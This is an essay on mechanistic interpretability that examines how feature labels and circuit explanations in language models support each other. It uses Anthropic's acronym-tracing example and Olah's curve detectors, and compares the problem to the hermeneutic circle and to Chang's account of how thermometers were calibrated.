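# The hermeneutic circle between feature labels and circuit explanations in neural networks

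## Features, circuits and the labels given to them

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations of neural networks to explain how they produce their behaviour. Researchers label parts of a network with short descriptions, such as "basketball" or "words that begin with D", and explain a behaviour by describing how the labelled parts affect one another. They often base a label partly on what the part does in such an explanation, and the explanation consists largely of labels, so a mistake in one can lead to a mistake in the other. Philosophers of interpretation call this kind of mutual dependence between part and whole the hermeneutic circle.

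### Neurons, heads and features

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. Every layer adds something to that vector. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the step as

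new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from several attention heads working in parallel. An attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then copies a weighted mixture of information from those tokens into the current position. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately and consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes it through a fixed nonlinear function and outputs one number, its activation. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more likely to come next.

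Early work labelled neurons, which seem the obvious parts to label, but one neuron often responds strongly to several apparently unrelated things. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call such a neuron polysemantic in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can also arise when the network has enough neurons for every concept.

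Researchers therefore train a second network to take the activations apart. A sparse autoencoder receives the vector *h* at one place in the model, turns it into a much longer list of numbers *z*, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds *h* from *z*. In its standard form, training minimises

‖*h* − rebuilt *h*‖² + λ · (sum of the sizes of the entries of *z*)

The first term penalises a bad copy, the second penalises activity, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of *z* is a feature. It has an activation on every token and a direction, which is the fixed vector it contributes to the copy whenever it is active.

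A transcoder has the same sparse middle but learns a different task. It takes what goes into an MLP layer and predicts what comes out, so that its features stand in for the computation of the layer, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes the state of the model at a single point. A team at the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. When the team put such features in place of all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model, the substitute chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. (The team had left out prompts on which the original model was wrong or very sure of itself.)

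Learned features tend to respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons do, but they can still mix them. In Ameisen and colleagues' account of how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one feature was more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan".

Researchers don't agree on what "feature" means. Barez and colleagues define it as a structure associated with a concept, whose activity predicts the concept and causally affects it. Under this definition, nothing counts as a feature until somebody has matched it with the right concept, so the label is part of the definition. From here on, "feature" means any unit that a researcher treats as one building block, whatever it is called, so a feature can exist and have the wrong label.

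### Circuits and attribution graphs

A circuit is a set of connected components, such as features, attention heads or whole MLP layers, that together produce a particular behaviour. The textbook example is a pair of attention heads that together continue repeated sequences in general. Rai and colleagues illustrate it with a text that contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later ends with another "D". At the position of "urs", one head stores the information that the previous token was "D". At the second "D", a head in a later layer reads that information and raises the logit of "urs".

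Circuits of features are much harder to see, because a single prompt can activate thousands of them. To find their way, researchers draw an attribution graph: a diagram, for one prompt, of which features influenced which others and the output, and by how much. Ameisen and colleagues introduce theirs with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The nodes of the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the candidate output tokens, and error nodes that stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. An edge is the direct effect of one node on another, and its size is a product:

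edge weight = activation of the source × connection weight from source to target

The connection weight measures how well the source's direction, once the network has carried it forward, matches the direction the target responds to. To make the edges add up, the team fixes the attention weights and the normalisation factors (which rescale the vectors between layers) at their values on that prompt, and adds a correction for the transcoder's errors. The edges into a feature then sum to its input, and the feature is active if this input exceeds its threshold.

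To illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers, suppose the target is a feature labeled "say DA_", which promotes continuations that start with DA. Its threshold is 1.5, and only three features feed into it.

| Source feature | Activation | Connection weight | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Digital" | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Analytics" | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Group" | 2.0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Sum | | | 3.0 |

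The sum of 3.0 is above the threshold, so the target is active. Removing "Digital" lowers the sum to 1.0 and turns the target off, while removing "Analytics" lowers it to 1.8 and only weakens the target. These are predictions from the graph, and researchers need to check them in the original network because the corrected substitute is built to match the original's activations on that one prompt and may do so by a different mechanism.

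The labels don't affect this arithmetic. If the first feature were labelled "words that begin with D", every number in the table would be the same, but somebody would write a different explanation underneath.

Real graphs are far larger. Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of edges. Their pruning step typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing 20% of the behaviour explained, and the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses transcoders confined to single layers, restricts the calculation from the start to the 7,500 most influential features. A person then has to read the graph, picking out paths and grouping similar features into units called supernodes. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method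 to a model that handles both images and text, human experts derive the final circuit from the graph. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) presents a pipeline that uses language models for some of this reading, though its tests cover only one model and a limited set of tasks.

Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why. In the acronym example, the graph shows the word "National" having almost no effect on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word contributes mainly through the attention weights, which their method cannot detect.

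### What a label rests on

The most common evidence for a feature's label is the set of passages on which the feature is most active. A researcher runs a large body of text through the model, collects these passages, and looks for what they share. This works well for features in early layers, many of which are active on one word or a few closely related ones.

In later layers, a feature's effect on the output is often more informative. Multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that produces the model's logits shows which tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses this method to label some features "hesitation output features" because they promote backtracking words such as "Wait".

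The two kinds of evidence can point to different labels for the same feature. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and finance but pushes the model towards the concept of war when amplified. Together these suggest something like trade wars and bidding wars, which neither kind of evidence would have suggested alone. The team tested labels from both sources in several models. For the input test, a language model read a label and wrote sentences that should activate the feature and sentences that should not. For the output test, a judge model used the label to pick which of three sets of text had been generated with the feature amplified. Labels from activating texts generally did better on the input test and labels from promoted tokens on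 the output test, often by wide margins, and combinations of the two usually did best overall. A label can therefore be accurate about when a feature is active without being very informative about its effect on the output.

That second matter requires an intervention, which is a change to a component's activity while the network runs. In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and measure the effect on the output. In patching, they replace the component's activation with its activation on a different prompt. In steering, they turn a feature up or down, or add its direction to the model's vectors, to change the output in a chosen way.

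Ameisen and colleagues ran a similar test on the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. When they reversed the sign of the features they had labelled as the final digit 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was unchanged and the last digit was the one 9 + 9 would give, which fits the labels well. But doing the same to the features for the final digit 9 gave 91, where the matching explanation (6 + 6) would give 92, and the team itself advises treating such numerology with caution.

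Features in the middle layers are the hardest to label because they tend to be more abstract. For these, Ameisen and colleagues also look at the other features each one connects to, so the circuit becomes evidence for the label.

### Automated labelling

A decomposition can contain millions of features, too many for any team to read through by hand, so language models now write most of the labels. One model describes a feature, and another uses the description to predict the feature's activity.

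*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes one such procedure. It measures a feature's activation on 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and rescales the values to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 is given five of the 20 fragments with the highest activation and proposes an explanation of when the feature is active. GPT-3.5, an older model, then simulates a feature that fits the explanation to predict the activation on each token of ten further fragments, five with high activation and five chosen at random. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses the same kind of score to choose a label, searching for the description whose simulated activity correlates best with the feature's real activity.

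A label made this way doesn't depend on any particular circuit, which makes it attractive as a starting point. But like other input evidence, it can miss the feature's effect on the output, which the score doesn't measure. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

The scores are also unreliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the details of the procedure in two language models and measured how each feature's score changed. Rewording a label made little difference to the simulation score, but drawing a different random sample of texts from the same collection made a large one. In the smaller model, the choice of sample alone accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the design of the sparse autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. The ten or twenty features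 that scored best on one sample did not reliably overlap with those that scored best on another. The wording of the labels stayed much the same by automatic measures of similarity, so agreement between labels is not evidence that their scores are reliable. The study examined only whether the scores are consistent, not whether they capture the right thing.

### The circle

Hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation, especially of texts and human actions. According to Inwood's *Hermeneutics* (1998), the hermeneutic circle is that we cannot understand a whole unless we understand its parts, or the parts unless we understand the whole. In the sentence "He left the float at the bank", the float may be the cash from a shop's till or part of an angler's tackle, and the bank may be a place that holds money or the side of a river. A reader uses a guess about the sentence to interpret each word,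 and uses the words to interpret the sentence. Both readings are coherent, so a reader who expects a sentence about fishing will find that every word fits, and rereading it will not reveal that the man was a shopkeeper.

Interpreting features and circuits, as in the work described above, resembles interpreting words and sentences. However, the researchers named here do not describe their work in terms of the hermeneutic circle, and a literature search found no published work that applies the term to circuit analysis. Unlike the reader of a sentence, these researchers can also change one part of the network and see what happens to the rest.

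A researcher labels some features, uses the labels to explain a circuit, and then revises the labels in light of the explanation. Repeating this process may lead to a stable and correct interpretation, or it may only strengthen the researcher's first guess. The interpretation may stop changing after a few rounds, but that does not show that it matches what the network does or that other researchers would reach it from a different starting point.

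## How labels and circuit explanations depend on each other in practice

Ameisen and colleagues explain how a model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", in enough detail to follow the analysis from the raw graph to the finished explanation. The organisation is fictional, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the abbreviation. The team pruned the graph, labelled the remaining features, grouped similar ones into supernodes and described how the supernodes affect one another. They then tested the description by changing the supernodes' activity. Every step except the pruning relies on the result of another step, sometimes a later one.

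### Pruning and labelling

The pruning algorithm estimates each node's influence on the output along every path through the graph. It keeps the most influential nodes until they account for a chosen share of the total influence, by default about 80%. The team set its thresholds by hand, trying to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read, and calls them arbitrary. For another acronym prompt, they report how the threshold changes the graph's size. Completeness, in the last column, measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph rather than from pruned nodes and transcoder errors.

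| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The threshold determines how much there is to explain before anyone has labelled anything. A researcher who keeps only 27 nodes will find it easier to write an explanation that covers them all, partly because the threshold has removed some nodes that might have contradicted it.

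Researchers label the features next. When they click on a feature, the team's interface displays the passages on which it is most active, the tokens it promotes, and its strongest inputs and outputs. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the same routine for an open-source version of the method. The user inspects a feature's neighbours and its top passages, writes a label, and groups nodes that "appear to perform similar functions". Neighbours that already have labels appear with those labels, so anyone who labels a feature late in the process reads earlier labels as evidence.

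A web copy of the acronym paper, *Circuit Tracing Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models*, preserves the interface's data for one later-layer feature. The team labelled it "say _DA_", where the underscores stand for other letters. The tokens the feature promotes most include "ada", "da", "das" and "dag", and its top passages contain abbreviations such as SEDA, JPDA and RDAR. Someone could have chosen the label from these tokens and passages alone, without ever seeing the graph.

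The feature's inputs tell a similar story. This is what four of the sources contribute, added up by supernode:

| Source | Edges into "say _DA_" | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| "Analytics" | 0.083, 0.065, 0.056, 0.047 | 0.251 |
| "Digital" | 0.098, 0.045, 0.017 | 0.160 |
| "say D_" | 0.054, 0.034, 0.019 | 0.107 |
| "Group" | 0.007, −0.005, −0.011 | −0.009 |

The words that supply the D and the A push the feature up, while "Group", which supplies the G, has almost no effect. This is what we would expect from the label if the names in the left-hand column are right. If the "Digital" features responded to something else, the table would no longer support the label. The third-largest single input to the feature, at 0.071, is an error node, which has no label and is left out of the finished explanation.

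The passages and promoted tokens already suggest the label "say _DA_", and the neighbours only confirm it. Neighbours matter more for the abstract features in the middle layers.

Ameisen and colleagues found that even imperfect labels let them see significant structure in their graphs. This is plausible because a rough label such as "something about acronyms" can be enough to tell which path a feature belongs to. The details are less certain, since the team also writes that its interpretations are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active.

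The team gives no measurements to support its preference for human labels over automated ones. A person working in the interface can see the graph, whereas automated labellers like those described earlier are given only passages of text. Human labels may be better for that reason, or they may just seem better because the person chose them with the explanation already in mind.

### Merging the "Digital" features

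Three features in the graph are active on the word "Digital", but they respond to it in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues merged them into one supernode because all that matters about the word for this prompt is that it starts with a D. The differences might matter in another setting. All three features have positive edges to the same set of later nodes.

Merging the three features is reasonable, but it depends on already having an idea of the circuit. Someone who thought the model was using the meaning of "digital" would have no reason to treat the initial letter as what mattered. They might still merge the features for a different reason, but they would then describe the supernode's contribution differently.

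The team says it sometimes groups features that are active in similar contexts, sometimes those that promote similar tokens, and sometimes those with similar edges, depending on which similarity matters for the claim it is making. The claim therefore helps determine the groups that are then used to state it. The supernode labelled "Michael Jordan" in the team's basketball example is a more extreme case, because its features have little in common outside that prompt. They include features sensitive to "Michael", a feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and some that also respond to unrelated things.

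The team generally wants the members of a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. A researcher can check both conditions in the graph without knowing any labels. These conditions rule out some groupings, but many others would pass.

Labels leave the arithmetic of the graph unchanged, but grouping does not. The team calculates the edge between two supernodes roughly as

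edge from group S to group T = weighted average, over the features in T, of their total input from S

and features that receive more of their input from outside T count for more. Because the formula adds up the inputs from every member of S, a group's edges depend on who is in it. In the table above, the strongest single edge comes from a "Digital" feature, but "Analytics" contributes more in total because it has four members. A further feature, with the label "Digital in compound nouns" (spelled "Ditigal" in the data), has an edge of 0.016 and is not in the "Digital" group, although one of the group's members has an edge of only 0.017. Adding it would raise the group's sum from 0.160 to 0.176. That wouldn't change the explanation in this case, but it illustrates that the arrows in a simplified diagram are partly the result of somebody's decisions.

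Ameisen and colleagues also tried to automate the grouping by clustering features by the directions they write or their connections in the graph. No method covered all the groupings they needed to illustrate their claims. By this standard, an algorithm falls short whenever it fails to produce the groups that the researchers' explanation calls for, even if the explanation is wrong. The result therefore shows that the simple clustering methods did not reproduce the team's judgement, but not whose groups were closer to the truth. The team calls its own grouping "inherently somewhat subjective" and leaves readers to decide whether the groups are sensible. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* uses a language model to do the grouping instead.

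The researchers had good reason to group features anyway. In one experiment, they wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features from larger transcoders tended to be even more specific. A label like "say 'during'" is therefore often too broad for any individual feature and fits only a group assembled by a person.

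### The explanation and its test

The finished explanation has three main paths, one for each word that supplies a letter. The feature groups for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote a D in the first position, an A in the second and a G in the third. These feed into "say DA_" and "say DAG", which raise the logit of the answer. Some features also directly affect the output. Two more groups represent being in an acronym and having an N at its start, which the model needs because the prompt already contains the N.

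The model takes the first letter of each word and puts the letters in order. Almost every term in this explanation is a label or depends on one. The diagram behind it is also selective. Ameisen and colleagues say that such diagrams contain the parts they consider most noteworthy and often leave out parts that are necessary but "boring", so they deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour a diagram accounts for on its own. Leaving out boring parts makes a diagram readable, but somebody has to judge which parts are boring, and they will do so with the explanation in mind.

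To test the explanation, the team reversed the sign of every feature in a supernode and measured the effect on the other supernodes and the output. Suppressing a word's features suppressed the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" suppressed "say DA_". Both results fit the explanation, but the team notes that its procedure nearly guarantees the direct effects, so only the effects further along are a real test.

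The test's results also depend on how the features were grouped. Reversing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the output, and the team had to push its activity to minus five times the original value to see a clear effect. They attribute this partly to the size of the group, since "say _A" contains one feature and "say D_" contains six. If they had grouped the features differently, the effects would have differed in size, and a reader might have concluded that a different letter mattered most.

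### Harmless and harmful dependence

The explanation could still be right, since using context to interpret things usually helps. The acronym example mostly shows a harmless kind of dependence, in which a label has its own support and the circuit makes it more specific. The passages show that three features respond to the word "digital". According to the circuit explanation, the word's first letter is what matters on this prompt. If that explanation were wrong, the features would still respond to "digital".

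The dependence is harmful when a label's only support is the explanation it is used to support. Suppose a middle-layer feature is active on passages with no clear common theme. It receives input from "Analytics" and feeds into "say DAG", so a researcher labels it "second letter is A". The researcher then cites the feature as evidence that the model works out the second letter separately. But the researcher already assumed this when choosing the label, so the feature adds no evidence for the explanation.

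Ameisen and colleagues do not draw this distinction, but one can apply it to their labels by setting aside the feature's place in the circuit and asking whether the remaining evidence still favours the label over the alternatives. "Digital" and "say _DA_" pass this test, but the hypothetical "second letter is A" does not. That label could still be correct, but it needs other evidence before it can support the explanation.

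Many labels will be only partly supported by evidence from outside the circuit. If the passages show that a feature relates to abbreviations, but only the circuit suggests which letter it handles, then "abbreviations" has independent support and the letter does not. The circularity can also involve several features. One feature might be labeled "first letter" because it feeds into "say D_", while the other is labeled "say D_" because it receives input from "first letter". Each label seems supported when examined alone, even though it depends on the other. This can also happen when researchers name attention heads after their role in a task.

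Evidence from outside the circuit can mislead too. In their addition example, Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabelled many features because they relied on text passages alone. Ignoring the circuit when choosing a label would therefore be a mistake. But researchers need to track where each piece of evidence came from, because they can't count the same observation as support for both the label and the explanation.

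A label based on a feature's role in a circuit can also hide how poorly the feature fits that role. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint review by researchers from five organisations, report that models have features for properties such as "begins with the letter A", especially on prompts about acronyms and rhymes, but that these features often match the task imperfectly. When a model has to find a rhyme for "bent", some features promote words ending in "-ent", but others promote words ending in "-nt", "-en" or "-es". The reviewers don't know whether the model really combines several rough rules or whether the transcoder has split up something simpler. Labelling the whole group "rhymes with bent" would make the explanation simpler but hide this uncertainty.

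### Settling, agreement and accuracy

If researchers keep revising the labels and the explanation in light of each other, the process may converge in any of three senses. The interpretation *settles* when another round of revision no longer changes it. Interpreters *agree* when they independently arrive at the same interpretation. The interpretation is *accurate* when it matches what the network does.

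Settling is the easiest to achieve and proves the least, because it shows only that the labels and the explanation fit each other. Different labels with a different explanation might fit just as well.

Suppose two researchers label the same imaginary middle-layer feature. One expects the model to build the acronym letter by letter, and labels the feature "second letter is A". The other expects the model to work out what kind of organisation the name refers to, and labels it "technical organisation". Either label would explain why the feature receives input from "Analytics" and feeds into "say DAG". Each researcher writes an explanation, checks the label against it, finds that it fits and stops. Both interpretations have settled after one round, but at most one of the labels can be correct.

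The two researchers need a test on which their labels predict different results, since rereading the graph won't help them. They could try the prompt "The National Dairy Auction Group (N", which names a non-technical organisation with the same initials. The feature should still be active if it tracks the second letter, but not if it tracks technical organisations. A single prompt wouldn't rule out every other label, but at least one of the researchers would have to change their mind.

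Researchers may also stop for practical reasons. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that an experienced person needs about two hours to analyse one prompt, citing a podcast from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs. For a graph with 200 nodes, that is just over half a minute per node, including grouping the nodes and tracing the paths. A reader can't tell from the finished interpretation whether it stopped changing because the researcher ran out of time or because it survived repeated attempts to improve it.

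Agreement between interpreters is stronger evidence, because the result is then less likely to depend on one person's first guess. The same source states that manual analysis "produces inconsistent taxonomies across researchers", which suggests that interpreters do not always agree. When they do, it matters how independent they were. Hanna and colleagues studied the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in a small open model, Gemma-2 (2B), and labelled some features "Texas", as an Anthropic study had done in a different model. They also repeated a second example from earlier work and report finding "the expected nodes". However, two of the four authors, Lindsey and Ameisen, had also worked on the original research.

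The repetition shows that the finding isn't confined to Anthropic's models. It is weaker evidence about the labels, because the people who labelled the features were looking for a "Texas" step. But Hanna and colleagues also suppressed the "Texas" features and amplified features they had labelled "California", and the model's most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, the capital of California. Expecting a "Texas" step could have influenced which features they chose, but it could not have made the model answer Sacramento.

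Researchers ultimately want accurate explanations, but an explanation's accuracy always has a limited scope. Lindsey and colleagues describe an attribution graph as a record of what the model did on one prompt, which does not directly give the general algorithm. Ameisen and colleagues could be right about every step from "Digital" to "DAG", and the same model could still use a different method for a longer name or for an abbreviation it has memorised.

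An interpretation can also be accurate without being final. A researcher might label a feature "digital", then "digital in lower case", and later "digital in lower case before a noun". If the feature is that specific, none of these labels was wrong, and each was more informative than the one before.

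## The view that moving between part and whole improves understanding

On the most optimistic view of the hermeneutic circle, moving back and forth between part and whole improves understanding. An interpreter starts with a rough idea of the whole, uses it to read the parts, and finds that some of them don't fit. The interpreter uses those parts to form a better idea of the whole, which makes the parts clearer. If this is right, a researcher can start with imperfect feature labels and still end up with good ones.

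### From a method of reading to a theory of understanding

The philologist Friedrich Ast made the circle a principle of interpretation in the early nineteenth century. The Cypress Institute (2017) quotes his "foundational law" of understanding, which is "to find the spirit of the whole through the individual" and to grasp the individual through the whole. Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, traces the circle's name to lectures that another philologist, August Boeckh, gave in 1809.

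The theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher developed the idea into a general method for understanding language. His grammatical interpretation compares a text's wording with the usage and genres of its time, and his psychological interpretation reconstructs what the author was thinking. He advised readers to skim a work for an overview before studying it closely. According to Razeghi, Schleiermacher thought the circle between part and whole wasn't vicious, because understanding develops through it.

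Schleiermacher's method has a fixed target, the author's meaning. According to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, he held that the interpreter's own situation can only get in the way. Each round should therefore remove some of the interpreter's distortions and bring the reading closer to what the author meant.

Wilhelm Dilthey extended interpretation from texts to artworks, actions and institutions, all of which he regarded as expressions of human experience. He contrasted this kind of understanding with the causal explanations of the natural sciences. A neural network seems to belong with the natural sciences, since a circuit is a causal mechanism and doesn't express anybody's experience.

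Martin Heidegger changed the question from how to interpret texts to what understanding is. In section 32 of *Being and Time* (1927), he argues that people always interpret things against a background they already have (fore-having), from some point of view (fore-sight) and with some concepts in mind (fore-conception). An interpreter must therefore already understand something of what they are interpreting. By the rules of logic, this is a vicious circle, because a proof must not presuppose what it is meant to establish. Heidegger replies that anyone who tries to avoid the circle, or puts up with it as a regrettable imperfection, has misunderstood what understanding is.

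Some starting points are still better than others. Heidegger writes in *Being and Time* that what matters is to come into the circle "in the right way". He says interpreters must work out their preconceptions from the things themselves, not take them from "fancies and popular conceptions". He doesn't give a procedure for telling the two apart, and a researcher with a mistaken idea of a circuit may sincerely believe that it came from the network. The Cypress Institute reports that critics accused Heidegger of sheltering his account from criticism. Others, including Dagfinn Føllesdal and Wolfgang Stegmüller, treat the circle as a problem of method.

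Inwood distinguishes Heidegger's circle between presuppositions and interpretation from the older circle between part and whole. Circuit analysis involves both. A label depends on the circuit explanation, and the explanation also depends on what the researcher, before opening the graph, expected the model to do.

### Gadamer on first guesses

Hans-Georg Gadamer built on Heidegger's account to describe what happens when somebody reads. In *Truth and Method*, first published in German in 1960, he writes that "a person who is trying to understand a text is always projecting". The reader expects a certain meaning and keeps revising that expectation while reading further. For Gadamer, understanding consists in this revision.

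Suppose the reader who took "He left the float at the bank" to be about fishing then reads "The cashier counted it twice". A cashier doesn't fit a fishing story, so the reader goes back, reads "float" as cash, and now expects a story about a shop. The first guess was still useful, because without any expectation the reader would not have noticed that the cashier was out of place.

Gadamer therefore asks readers to be aware of their bias rather than neutral, so that the text can "assert its own truth" against what they expected it to mean. Joel Weinsheimer and Donald Marshall, who translated Gadamer's *Truth and Method*, explain that the kind of experience he has in mind overturns an existing perspective, which we then recognise as wrong or at least narrow.

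Readers can notice a misfit only if they expect the text to fit together. Gadamer calls this expectation the fore-conception of completeness: we assume that a text forms a coherent whole until we find that we can't read it that way. Literariness' *Key Theories of Hans Georg Gadamer* (2017) describes the encounter with the text as disrupting this assumption. The assumption is useful partly because it can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a much earlier example, in which Thomas Aquinas presupposed that Aristotle's work was broadly unified, compared some texts with the rest of it, and came to question whether they were authentic.

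However, assuming that a text is coherent can hide a misfit, because a reader may reinterpret an awkward sentence until it agrees with the rest. The literary critic E. D. Hirsch warned that readings tend to confirm themselves in this way. Gadamer's account works only if readers sometimes give up their guess about the whole when a part doesn't fit, and being aware of their bias doesn't guarantee that they will.

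### Thermometers without a secure starting point

It is easier to tell whether understanding improved in the history of temperature, which the philosopher of science Hasok Chang recounts in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). To make a thermometer scale, people needed fixed points, such as the boiling point of water. The Roots of Progress' review of the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, raises the problem of how they could verify that a fixed point was constant before they had a thermometer.

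Thermometer makers also had to determine temperatures between the fixed points. A liquid thermometer shows temperature as the height of a column, so they needed to know how the height depends on temperature. To find this out by experiment, they would have had to know the temperatures already. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement. His figures in NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature* show that the difficulty was practical. They compare thermometers filled with three liquids, all set to agree at 0 and 100 degrees.

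| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the water thermometer reads 26. Each gives a consistent account of temperature if we assume that its liquid expands evenly. We can't use the fixed points to tell which is right, because both thermometers are calibrated to agree there.

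Chang calls the way out epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast summarizes it, we begin from an imperfect position and use the results of our inquiry to refine and correct it. People first judged heat by touch. They accepted early instruments because these broadly agreed with touch, then trusted the instruments over touch when the two conflicted. For example, if you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both.

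In the 1840s, the physicist Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature by testing whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass diverged at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different densities agreed well. This was a reason to prefer air thermometers, although instruments that agree can all be wrong.

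William Thomson later defined an absolute temperature that didn't depend on any particular substance. To connect it to real instruments, he and James Joule measured how much gases cooled when forced through a porous plug, and used the result to correct gas thermometers. They had to measure the cooling with ordinary thermometers, whose scale was itself in question. This works because a small error in the measurement causes only a small error in the correction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gas thermometer is wrong by 0.1 degrees and experimenters calculate the correction from measurements that are 1% too high. The correction comes out as 0.101 degrees, and the remaining error is only 0.001 degrees. In general, if

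error after a round = *k* × error before it

and *k* is always below some fixed number less than 1, the error shrinks towards zero, however large it was at first.

Chang names two kinds of improvement that come from iteration, enrichment and self-correction. Enrichment keeps earlier knowledge and adds to it, for instance by giving more precise readings or covering a wider range. Self-correction changes an assumption the inquiry began with, as when people came to trust thermometers over touch. People could judge both kinds of improvement without comparing an instrument to the true temperature, by checking whether readings were more precise, more consistent and usable in more situations.

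This strongly supports the optimistic view because it shows that a circular process can produce reliable knowledge, though not that every circular process will. Nobody has a value of *k* for revising labels and circuit explanations. A wrong label can also change the whole explanation, as "technical organisation" would in the acronym example, so a small mistake in one may cause a large mistake in the other.

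### The argument for curve detectors

The nearest counterpart in circuit analysis comes from early work on vision models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that certain neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, detect curves. Their reasoning moves between part and whole in much the same way, though they compared their work to biology rather than hermeneutics. In a talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) said that to reverse engineer a network we need to understand its weights, which we can do only if we understand the neurons.

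InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, in which a neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. Its curve detectors, in an early layer called mixed3b, respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments for the label. The first four don't rely on the circuit.

1. **Feature visualisation.** The team used an algorithm to create images that activate a neuron as strongly as possible, and the images contained curves. Everything in such an image is there because it increased the activation, which makes this evidence of cause rather than mere correlation.
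2. **Dataset examples.** The photographs that activate a neuron most strongly contain curves in the expected orientation. Those that activate it moderately tend to contain flawed curves or curves at a slightly different angle.
3. **Synthetic examples.** The neurons respond as expected to drawn curves, and do not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
4. **Joint tuning.** When the team rotated a photograph, one curve detector gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next orientation took over.

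In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied these responses in more detail. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated a particular neuron. His four categories (curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images, and curves facing the wrong way) separated cleanly by activation. The team also used drawn angles to test whether the neuron responded to any shape with the right orientation. Angles did activate it, but the response grew as the team rounded the corner into a curve. This is useful evidence for the label because the test could have contradicted it.

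When the team weighted the hand-sorted activations by size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the neuron's average output. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the neuron by mistake. To check, they multiplied the previous layer's activations by the weights into the neuron, much as one calculates an edge in an attribution graph, and made images of the result. These images showed subtle curves in many photographs that Cammarata hadn't classified as curves. He had also been seeing afterimages from looking at so many curves, so his judgement was an imperfect standard.

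This could be the self-correction that Chang describes, with evidence about the neuron correcting its first label. The team could also have been protecting the label when it explained away images that seemed to count against it. The images made from the previous layer support the first reading, because they show which parts of a photograph caused the response. But the team doesn't report how much of the remaining 45% this accounts for.

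The other three arguments in *Zoom In* use the circuit. The fifth is about how the network builds a curve detector from earlier neurons. A five-by-five grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a later one with the same orientation. The positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them, so the later neuron activates when the earlier one detects short pieces of curve in the right places. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, and the whole pattern rotates with the orientation of the later neuron. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause of activation, although they did not understand many smaller weights.

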